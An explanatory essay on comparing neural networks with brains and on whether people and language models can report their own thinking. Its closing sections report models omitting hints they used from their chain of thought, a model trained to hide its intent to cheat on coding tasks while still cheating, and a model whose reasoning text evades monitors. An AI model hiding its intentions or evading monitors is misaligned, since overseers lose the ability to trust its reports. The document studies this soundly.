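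But Network A's activations are (3.2, 2.4) for the cat, (4, 3) for the dog, (−1.8, 2.4) for the car and (−2.4, 3.2) for the truck. They are the brain's firing rates rotated by about 37 degrees, and a rotation leaves every distance unchanged. (Some versions of RSA use other measures of distance, which a rotation can change.) In the brain, one neuron responds only to animals and the other only to vehicles. In Network A, the second unit responds to all four pictures at similar strengths, so nobody could use the match to pair units with neurons. If single neurons are the right units of explanation, as Cammarata argues for language models, RSA can give a perfect score to two systems that share none of those units.

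RSA is one of many ways to compare neural populations. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* mentions a review that found well over 30. Some are nearly the same method under different names. Centered kernel alignment, the standard choice in machine learning, is equivalent to RSA when RSA includes a step that subtracts averages, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

### Predicting brain activity from a network

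The other common approach is an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a stimulus. The researcher gives a network the same pictures or sentences that a person saw, takes the activations x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on from one layer, and predicts the response of a neuron or voxel as a weighted sum:

ŷ = b + w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>

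The weights are the ones that make the following total as small as possible over the training stimuli, where y is the measured response:

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ(w<sub>1</sub>² + w<sub>2</sub>² + … + w<sub>n</sub>²)

The second term penalizes large weights, which matters because a layer often has more units than the experiment has stimuli. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses on stimuli not used in the fitting.

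Even a perfect model's predictions wouldn't correlate at 1 with measured brain responses, because a brain responds a little differently each time it receives the same stimulus. The highest correlation a model could reach is called the noise ceiling. If a voxel's responses to the same pictures on two occasions correlate at 0.64, then about 64 percent of the variation comes from the pictures and the rest is noise. A model that predicted the picture-driven part exactly would correlate with a single measurement at √0.64 = 0.8. A model that scores 0.6 reaches 0.6/0.8 = 75 percent of the ceiling and explains 0.75², or about 56 percent, of the variation that any model could explain.

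Martin Schrimpf, who runs a laboratory at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, built a platform called Brain-Score to make such comparisons routine. According to Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand — and Control — the Brain*, the platform holds nearly a hundred sets of human data, and researchers have used it to test thousands of models. Schrimpf thinks that models of vision and language are approaching the ceiling and therefore starting to align with the brain. In 2021, he and his colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings from people reading or hearing language, and the best model explained nearly all the explainable variation in one fMRI dataset.

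These models can also help control brain activity. In 2023, Schrimpf and other researchers used a model to find sentences that should increase or decrease activity in the brain's language areas, and scans of people reading them showed the predicted changes. This is a harder test than predicting responses to an existing set of sentences, because the researchers chose the new sentences to have extreme effects.

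### High scores with the wrong explanation

The near-perfect result on language depended partly on how the researchers had divided the data. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalyzed the datasets. Splitting the data randomly could put sentences from the same passage in both the training and test sets. Brain signals recorded close together in time tend to be similar whatever the sentences mean, so a dummy model given only information about which recordings were close together beat the language models. The group also found that untrained language models predicted nothing beyond what a sentence's length and its position in the passage already predicted.

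Mariya Toneva, a computer scientist who compares language models with brains, found a similar problem with words. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models trained only on text that could predict activity in the auditory cortex, including regions that process speech sounds. Longer written words usually have more sounds, so a model that represents the number of letters can predict activity in a region that tracks the number of sounds. When her group located the information about word length inside the model and disrupted it, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. They thought of this explanation because the auditory cortex is fairly well understood, and in a less familiar region they might have mistaken the successful prediction for a discovery.

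Another difficulty is that very different networks get similar scores. In 2024, Colin Conwell and colleagues used 224 vision networks to predict fMRI responses to photographs. With other factors equal, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a picture, did about as well as transformers, which let distant parts of the picture interact directly. The choice of training images mattered more. At least some of these networks must process pictures differently from the brain, and the scores don't show which.

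An encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a network's features, can ignore the features it doesn't need. If a brain region represents shape and colour, and a network represents shape, colour and a hundred other things, the fitted weights on the other hundred can be near zero and the network still gets a perfect score. Predicting the network's features from the brain region would give a much lower score, because the other hundred couldn't be recovered from it.

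Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar, at York University in Canada, ran this reverse test. Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026) reports that they recorded from 288 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys, using 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. Vision networks predicted the neurons' responses reasonably well, but those responses predicted many of the networks' features poorly. Making a network larger, or training it for a single task, improved the usual score but worsened the reverse one. WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026) adds that the test included 300 further images in other styles, such as simplified drawings.

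The 288 recorded sites are a tiny sample of the inferotemporal cortex, so the missing features might exist in neurons that nobody recorded. Muzellec and Kar have a good control for this. Recordings from each monkey predicted those from the other, so samples of this size can capture most of what another sample contains. This doesn't rule out features that are rare in both monkeys or that belong to a different brain area. But the features with a counterpart in the neurons also better predicted how people and monkeys performed, which would be surprising if sampling alone determined which features had counterparts.

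### Making the models disagree

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University who led the development of RSA, thinks researchers should choose stimuli on which the models make different predictions. If two models each classify 99 of 100 ordinary digits correctly, they give the same answer on at least 98, and those 98 can't show which model is more like a person. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), he describes "controversial" images, which one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. The researchers show these images to people and see which model's answers are closer to the people's.

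To make such an image, a computer starts from an arbitrary picture and adjusts the pixels step by step so that one model becomes more confident that it shows a 3 and the other that it shows a 7. This is much like feature visualization, except that the aim is to make two models disagree rather than to activate one unit.

Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Kriegeskorte published a test of this in 2020. Most of their digit classifiers were discriminative, meaning that they had learned only which label goes with which image. One generative model had learned what each digit tends to look like, and it classified an image by finding which digit could best reproduce it. All the models did well on ordinary digits, but the generative model came closest to people's judgements on the controversial ones. For small photographs of objects, a hybrid of the two approaches came closest. None of the models fully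 explained people's judgements.

Kriegeskorte and other colleagues later did something similar with language, using pairs of sentences that two models ranked in opposite order of likelihood. Of nine models, GPT-2 matched people's choices most closely, but some of its choices were still clearly inhuman.

Controversial stimuli address a weakness of brain scores, and they are cheap to use because many of the experiments need only people's answers, not a scanner. They can't show that the winning model is right, since it only has to beat the other candidates. The images can also look very strange, so people might use a strategy they don't use for ordinary digits. But a model of how people recognise digits should still predict how they respond to strange-looking ones.

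### Mechanisms found in a network first

If a network passes these tests, neuroscientists can look inside it for ideas about the brain. *Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* describes two ways to do this. In the first, researchers work out how a network does something and then look for the same mechanism in a brain. In the second, they start from a match between a network and a brain region and use interpretability to find which parts of the network produce the match. Toneva's work on word length is an example of the second approach, and it showed that the match was misleading.

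The best example of the first route predates the term "mechanistic interpretability". In 2013, Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues published recordings from monkeys that watched coloured, moving dots. A cue told the monkeys whether to report the colour or the direction of motion. Both kinds of information reached the prefrontal cortex, so the brain had not blocked the irrelevant kind early on. To find out how the monkeys could still ignore it, the researchers trained an artificial network on the same task and worked out how the network ignored it.

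A simplified version describes the network's state with two numbers. Whatever the cue, evidence about motion pushes the state by (1, 1), and evidence about colour pushes it by (1, −1). The network settles after each push, and the cue determines which part of the push has a lasting effect on the decision, so only the relevant evidence affects it in the end. When motion matters, the lasting effect is half the sum of the push's two numbers, which is 1 for motion and 0 for colour. When colour matters, it is half their difference, which is 0 for motion and 1 for colour.

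The network's activity resembled the monkeys', so its mechanism was a plausible explanation, but not the only one. In 2025, Marino Pagan and colleagues, including Mante and Sussillo, showed mathematically that a network can solve this kind of task in three basic ways or by mixing them. The 2013 mechanism was one of the three, and the existing recordings were compatible with any mixture. They then trained many rats on a similar task with sounds. The rats performed about equally well but used different mixtures. The theory correctly predicted a link between each rat's neural activity and its behaviour.

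The mechanism turned out to be one of several that animals use, which is a good outcome for a hypothesis taken from a network. The hypothesis also gave neuroscientists something they lacked, since the recordings alone hadn't suggested it. However, the network was small and the task was simple. The original comparison would also have been misleading without further research, because a resemblance between one network and a few monkeys couldn't rule out the alternatives.

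Hodžić's *Computational model discovers new types of neurons hidden in decade-old dataset* describes a more recent case, which started from a model of the loop between the cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions. Anand Pathak and Richard Granger at Dartmouth wired the model by hand, and their team had it sort patterns of dots into two groups, as monkeys had done in an experiment published in 2014. As the model learned, some of its neurons kept predicting the wrong answer, and their signal grew stronger. The team included Earl Miller, who had worked on the original study, so they could check the monkey recordings, where they found the same signal.

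This was a real prediction, because nobody had fitted the model to neural data. It is less useful as evidence about trained networks, since the designers had copied the brain's wiring. The recordings show only that the neurons exist. The team suggests that these neurons keep alternatives in reserve in case the rules change. Testing that would require silencing the neurons and seeing whether animals become slower to switch.

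Researchers can also start with a network fitted to the brain and shrink it until they can understand it. Benjamin Cowley and colleagues did this for V4, an area in the middle of the visual system (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 2026). They trained large models to predict how neurons in macaques respond to pictures, and these beat competing models by more than 30 percent. They then compressed the models to about a thousandth of the size. The compact models all began with similar detectors for edges and colours but combined them differently. Some of the modelled neurons preferred dots.

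Anyone recording from V4 can check the preference for dots by showing an animal dots. Checking the steps that lead to this preference is much harder, because it requires measuring what the cell's inputs do. Until someone does that, the compact model is a detailed hypothesis about the circuit, but it is small enough for people to read, unlike most networks with a high brain score.

### Looking inside a brain-to-speech decoder

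Neuroscientists also use networks to decode brain activity, and interpretability tools can show how these decoders work, as in the POYO+ study. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) applied activation patching to a decoder that turns brain recordings into speech. Such decoders could help people who can't speak, but they need to work on imagined speech, which is often harder to decode than words spoken aloud.

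The recordings came from electrodes inside the brain of one person, who said sentences aloud, mouthed them silently or imagined saying them. The decoder's first stage uses 64 channels to pick out short patterns in the signals. A recurrent stage then combines these patterns over time to predict a spectrogram, a chart of the strength of each sound frequency from moment to moment. The score is the correlation between the predicted and correct spectrograms. Without intervention, it was 0.752 for speech said aloud, 0.725 for imagined speech and 0.569 for mouthed speech.

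Maghsoudi and Mishra then decoded imagined speech while replacing some of the decoder's activations with ones from the same sentence said aloud. In the partial tests, they kept a chosen part of the activations from that spoken sentence and took the rest from another spoken example.

| Intervention while decoding imagined speech | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.725 |
| Replace a whole layer | 0.954 |
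| Keep 16 chosen channels | 0.666 |
| Keep 16 random channels | 0.564 |
| Keep a chosen quarter of the recurrent stage | 0.462 |
| Keep a random quarter of the recurrent stage | 0.398 |

They conclude that the gap between spoken and imagined speech comes mainly from how the decoder organises information, not from signal quality. The whole-layer result can't show this. Replacing a whole layer's activations with those from spoken speech stops the original input from affecting anything after that layer, so the decoder is decoding the spoken speech. The new activations also carry over whatever was better about the spoken recordings.

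The size of the effect is puzzling too. If the patched decoder is just decoding speech said aloud, it should score 0.752, but it scored 0.954. Patching in the opposite direction gave a score of 0.177, although imagined speech normally scores 0.725. Something other than the patch must differ between these measurements, such as the sentences or the spectrograms used for comparison.

In the more informative partial tests, the chosen channels beat random ones by about 0.1, which suggests that some channels carry more of the useful information than others. But every partial patch did worse than leaving the decoder alone, so this doesn't show that the chosen channels are enough for good decoding. In the opposite direction, chosen and random channels both scored 0.575. Changing one unit at a time had little effect, changing a small group could help, and changing a larger group made results worse.

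The study used one participant and one decoder, so it provides little evidence about how brains represent imagined speech. But it shows that researchers can apply interpretability tools to this kind of decoder, and that patching requires as much care here as in a language model.

### Whether predicting the brain will explain it

Some researchers now want to train very large networks directly on brain data instead of using networks built for other purposes. These foundation models learn from recordings of many individuals and then adapt to new tasks. The Transmitter reports that Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink were among those that released or started building such models of human or mouse brains in 2026.

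On 11 November 2026, The Journal of Neuroscience published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist who works on what brain research can offer AI safety. They disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

There are good reasons to expect the predictions to keep improving. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that much of a neural population's activity follows collective patterns that are similar across individuals and can be recovered from different sets of neurons. A model can therefore learn from many animals at once, even though no two have the same neurons. The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity* argues that larger models, more computing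 power and data from natural settings will uncover the principles behind brain function. The datasets are already large for neuroscience. Two of the first foundation models used recordings from about 135,000 mouse neurons and more than 1,000 hours of fMRI, according to The Transmitter's *AI can't solve the brain without data that fit together*, which credits years of work on shared data standards for this progress.

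Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts brain responses to films, speech and text. IBM's *The brain in the machine* reports that the model can make predictions for stimuli, and sometimes for people, that were not in its training data, though its creators say that experiments still have to confirm these predictions. Even if nobody understood how the model works, a researcher with a hundred ideas and enough scanner time for five could use it to pick the most promising ones.

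Explaining the brain with these models is harder than predicting its activity. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, worries about explaining one black box with another, and The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers will need to understand the models' mechanisms before the models can transform the field. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) also distinguishes predicting the brain accurately from understanding it. The word-length result supports this distinction because it shows how a model can predict a brain region's activity for a reason unrelated to what the region does.

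The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that foundation models of animals have to include muscles and mechanics as well as the positions of body parts on video. It gives the example of a dead trout that undulates in a current and surges upstream towards a rock, moved entirely by the way its body interacts with the water. A model trained on videos of live trout might learn to predict this movement from brain activity, and anyone who trusted the model would credit the brain with something the body does on its own.

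This point is strong for movement but seems weaker for a question like how the visual cortex recognises a face in a photograph, where the body contributes much less while the picture is on the screen. A defender of the essay would reply that how an animal moves determines what it senses, and that feedback is common throughout the nervous system. That is true, but researchers have learned a lot about vision from animals that kept their heads still, so at least some explanations can leave out the body.

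Toneva proposes a middle course of treating AI models as "model organisms", like mice or fruit flies. Mice weren't designed to test theories of the brain, and biologists had to find out how they work before learning anything about people from them. Similarly, neuroscientists would use interpretability to find the mechanisms in a language model, then disrupt them to see which ones matter for predicting the brain. This is a sensible way to use a system that nobody designed as a theory, but the comparison overstates how readily findings from language models apply to people. A mechanism found in a mouse has a good chance of existing in people because we share ancestors, and we don't have that reason to expect the same of a mechanism found in a language model.

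Toneva's remedy is to make the models more like brains. In brain-tuning, as she calls it, researchers train a language model further on brain recordings of people doing something natural, such as listening to an audiobook. She reports that the tuned models predict brain activity better even for new people and new stories, and that word length alone does not explain the improvement. A better score is less surprising after such training, so it is weaker evidence that the model and the brain work alike. The results on new people are more impressive, and the features behind them could be worth testing in experiments. Tuning a large model takes more brain data than one study usually collects.

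Foundation models of the brain could make all of this easier, because researchers can ablate and patch them freely. Some have already begun to analyse their internals. *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, for example, studies a model that predicts neural activity from video. But Muzellec and Kar's results suggest that many of the mechanisms found in these models may not exist in the brain, so each one would need its own experiment, as the 2013 mechanism did.

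Sussillo has worked in both fields, with almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and a post at Stanford. The Transmitter's interview *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (27 October 2026) suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still contribute something to AI in the long term. AI is already helping neuroscience, and Sussillo's work with Mante is one of the better examples. It is much harder to judge whether neuroscience will help AI. When networks were crude, almost any fact about the brain could suggest an improvement, but engineers now have systems that work very well and that they can study directly. To help them, a discovery about brains would have to include something they couldn't find more easily by experimenting on the networks.

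## What people and models can report about their own thinking

When two people both answer 408 to 17 × 24, we can ask each of them how they did it. Language models can answer the same question, and many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. Asking is the easiest method in either field because it requires no brain scanner or access to a model's weights. But a fluent and sincere account can be wrong, and psychologists were studying when this happens long before language models existed.

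### Reasons people give for their choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

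In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered some apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10 to 20 percent, so the cues changed the answers of about one student in ten. Students could remember the word pairs but almost never offered them as reasons. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But the number who reported an effect had little to do with the number the cues had influenced. For some cues nobody reported an effect, and for others far more students reported one than could have experienced it.

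Nisbett and Wilson thought that when people can't observe what caused a judgement, they explain it by consulting a theory about what would plausibly cause it. They had students read a sad passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86 percent of those who read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the description predicted much the same effect. They couldn't have been reporting an effect they had observed in themselves, so the other students' answers needn't have come from introspection either.

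Explanations of this kind will often be right, because plausible causes are often the real ones. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they predicted what would matter no better than their participants did. Their experiments therefore show that the reasons people give can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens in daily life. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes even the usual reading of the stocking study, arguing that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. This objection has some merit, since a shopper could report accurately that the last pair felt softest without knowing that its position had made it feel that way.

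The stocking study also can't show which shoppers were wrong, only that many must have been. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual people's errors. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over a photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Three of those times, the experimenter had used a card trick to swap the chosen photograph for the other one.

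People noticed at once in only 46 of the 354 trials (13 percent) in which the researchers swapped the face they had chosen for the other one. Even counting every later sign of suspicion, people detected no more than 26 percent of the swaps. They explained choices they hadn't made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as choices they had. Some cited features that only the face they hadn't chosen had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original face, so people could retain some memory of their real choice after the swap. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

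### When thinking aloud works

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied to the sceptics that a report's accuracy depends on what the experimenter asks for. In their model, people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Someone working out 17 × 24 might think "340, plus 68" in words and can say them aloud. Someone who pictures a rectangle cut into two parts has to put the picture into words first, which takes more work but still draws on something already in mind. Either person may never have attended to why they split 24 into 20 and 4, in which case they will have to infer a reason if the experimenter asks for one.

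On this account, a report is most informative when people talk about a specific problem while working on it and say only what is already on their minds. It is less informative when an experimenter waits until the end of a long session and asks how they generally solved the problems. By then they have forgotten most of the details, and practice may have made some steps automatic. For example, someone who now remembers that 17 × 24 is 408 no longer works through any steps they could report.

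Ericsson and Simon wanted researchers to treat even good reports as data that a theory of someone's thinking has to explain, much like response times, rather than take them at face value. Someone who is asked whether they used subgoals can say yes without having used any. But if they immediately describe particular subgoals that fit the problem and the other evidence, it is hard to explain how they could do that without having used them.

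In a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson retell, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within about 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. When asked how they had thought of it, they said things like "It just dawned on me". Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless, and all of them credited that hint. They could report the idea accurately, since it had their full attention, but not what had produced it.

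### Whether a chain of thought mentions what mattered

A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, resembles a transcript of someone thinking aloud. The model also reads this text as it continues, so the text can be part of the computation as well as a report on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early tests of whether Claude models rely on the text, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or added mistakes. If a researcher changes "340 + 68" in the reasoning to "340 + 78", a model that relies on the text should answer 418, while one that had already reached its answer will still give 408.

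A model can rely on its written reasoning and still leave something important out of it. To test for this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent.

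This is almost the same experiment as the one with "ocean–moon", and researchers again have to subtract the answers that would have changed to A by chance. It works better on models because a student can't unlearn a word pair and answer again, but researchers can ask a model the same question with and without the hint as often as they like. They can therefore estimate the hint's effect on each question, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could estimate the word pairs' effect only for a group.

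Later results suggest that no single rate describes how faithful a model's reasoning text is. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison, limited to one kind of hint, in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. It also cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones, so someone who tested only harmful hints would have thought its reports were highly faithful. The model may mention harmful hints more often because it can argue against them, whereas a helpful hint just makes the answer seem obvious.

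Planted hints are somewhat artificial, but models also give misleading reasoning without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines ordinary benchmark questions, including cases where a model contradicts itself by giving the same answer to a question and its reverse. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, with a reasonable-looking argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real basis for its answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on these tests, but their reasoning still wasn't entirely faithful.

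### A wrong account of addition

In the hint tests, models left something out of their explanations, but Claude 3.5 Haiku described the wrong method altogether when asked how it had added 36 and 59. Anthropic's researchers traced the addition using attribution graphs, which show the features that influenced an answer. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, and another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these pick out 95. The model instead described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

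Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, liken this mismatch to choice blindness, though they say the evidence for such a dissociation in models is still limited. Maier's pendulum may be a closer comparison, since nobody had tricked the model about what it did. Its training data contains many explanations of how people add and very few of how language models do, so the schoolbook method is the most plausible theory available to it. The mismatch also doesn't show that the model is hiding anything. If the two pathways never produce anything the model can put into words, it can't give a better account.

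### Asking a model about an inserted concept

Researchers can put a thought into a model themselves instead of having to trace the ones it already has. They record the model's activations while it responds to a request about a concept such as bread, then subtract its average activations for many other concepts. The result is a direction that represents bread. They add this direction to the model's activations, tell the model that they may have injected a "thought", and ask whether it detects one.

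Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, reported an injected thought and correctly connected it with text in capital letters. It was one of the most successful models but succeeded in only about 20 percent of trials, even with the injection at the best strength and layer. Anthropic's production models almost never reported an injected thought in control trials, where the researchers injected nothing.

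The result is interesting because the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose there are 50 trials with an injection and 50 without. A model that detects 20 percent of the injections and never gives a false alarm reports an injection ten times, always correctly. If it also reported one in 20 percent of the control trials, half of its reports would be wrong, and it would do no better than guessing. Naming the concept is weaker evidence, because pushing a model's activations towards bread makes it more likely to output "bread" whether or not it has detected anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, therefore scores detection separately from naming, and its prompt tells the model that half the trials are controls.

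The version of Claude that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge could have worked out from its own text that something was wrong. But in the successful trials, Opus 4.1 reported the injection before the concept had appeared in its text, so it must have used some internal information.

It is less clear what kind of information that was. An injection puts the model in an unusual state, and a model that can detect this may not be able to observe its ordinary thoughts. The prompt also introduces the idea of an injected thought and invites the model to talk about one. Opus 4.1 called the inserted concept "overly intense", which the Anthropic paper acknowledges may be an embellishment that the prompt encouraged. A model can evidently identify the concept correctly and still make up details about it, much as people do when they explain a choice.

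Anthropic also ran an experiment that closely resembles choice blindness studies. The researchers put an unrelated word into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Normally, the model said the word was an accident. When the researchers also inserted the word's concept into the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. This suggests that the model judges what it meant partly from its earlier activations, not only by rereading the text.

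### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, proposed by Bernard Baars in the 1980s, is an account of which thoughts people can report. It holds that the brain is made up of many specialised processes, such as those for vision and movement, which mostly run in parallel and without awareness. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processes, which can then use it for speech, memory or reasoning. The workspace holds very little at a time, so its possible contents compete for entry. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on neurons with long connections across the cortex. It predicts that entry is all or nothing. About a quarter of a second after a faint stimulus, activity either dies away or spreads widely and persists, which they call ignition. The theory explains what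 people can report and use, but philosophers disagree about whether that also explains what experience feels like.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They started with report, and searched each layer for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Leaving out a rescaling step, their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives every word a score:

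scores = W × J × h

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, J is the average effect that a small change in h has on the final layer's activations, and W is the model's table for converting final-layer activations into word scores. Averaging over 1,000 prompts helps the lens pick out directions that dispose the model to say a word, such as "spider", across many contexts. If a direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.6 in one context and lowers it by 0.6 in another, the effects cancel. Gurnee and colleagues call the space of activations built from a few of the directions the lens keeps the J-space.

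The J-space accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in a layer's activations but has a large influence on what the model reports. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item before it answered. When they swapped only the part of the representation inside the J-space, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remaining 93 percent or so.

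This isn't very surprising by itself, since the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on the model's output. More surprisingly, the same directions also represent intermediate steps that never appear in the output. Given "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model outputs 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space before it does. Replacing "spider" with "ant" there changes the output to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed one unstated step, this kind of replacement produced the matching answer 70 percent of the time.

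The theory also predicts that well-practised processes run without the workspace. To test this, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Normal answer | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
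| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after the researchers add a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently has other information about the language. It uses this information to continue the passage and to detect a change of language, but not to name the language or retrieve related facts. Similarly, a person can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

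Other results fit the theory less neatly. About 25 of the directions are active at once, far more than the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. But many of them correspond to aspects of the same idea, and when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. The researchers also tested for ignition by mixing the input for two countries in different proportions. Early layers changed gradually with the mixture, while layers from a little over a third of the way through the model onward switched sharply from one country to the other.

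### How far the comparison holds

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, but they think that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". Their commentary isn't fully independent, because Anthropic invited it and the two sides exchanged drafts while the research was still changing, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models. The researchers have released their code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model. *J-Space* also points out that the finding doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

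There is good evidence that some of a model's representations are available for both report and flexible reasoning, while many others aren't. The evidence that this resembles the brain's mechanism is weaker. Information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction, whereas the brain's workspace is thought to depend on loops of activity that sustain a thought. A model can also draw on its activations for any earlier word, while a person's working memory fades within seconds. Gurnee and colleagues found no clear counterpart to the brain's separate specialised processes.

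The distinction between flexible and automatic tasks also needs more work. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need it. The finding that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition, so it would prove nothing. The lens also covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary can name with a single token, and replacements worked poorly for number words.

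The J-space helps to explain why a model's account of its own arithmetic might be partly right. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in the J-space in that order. These are the steps a person would say aloud. But the model's description of how it got from 4 and 17 to 21 could still be wrong. Ericsson and Simon made a similar distinction for people, between the result of each step and the process that produces it.

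### What carries over from people to models

Psychologists' experimental designs also work well on AI models. Tests that give a model a hint resemble the word-pair experiment, and tests that alter its replies resemble the experiment with swapped photographs. Researchers can also compare a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's. In 2024, Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues trained a model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model did better, which suggests that it had some information about itself that the second lacked, although this advantage didn't hold for more complex tasks.

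Global workspace theory arguably helped AI researchers more than any single design did, because once they had found the J-space, they knew from the theory to check for limited capacity, broadcasting and sudden entry. Dehaene and Naccache describe swapping one conscious content for another as "a dream for neuroscientists", and neuroscientists can now at least see the results of such an experiment in a system that might work similarly.

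The conditions for trusting a report are less likely to carry over to models. Ericsson and Simon could assume that thinking aloud mostly does not change the thinking and that nobody had spent months rewarding participants for what they said, but developers do reward models for what they write. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra controls the text better, includes less incriminating information, and can sometimes evade monitors when told to try.

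Looking inside a model provides a partial check on what it reports. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and left them out of its answer. The J-space contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, so it had apparently recognised that they were fake without saying so. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic enough to bypass the J-space, much as continuing a passage in Spanish does.

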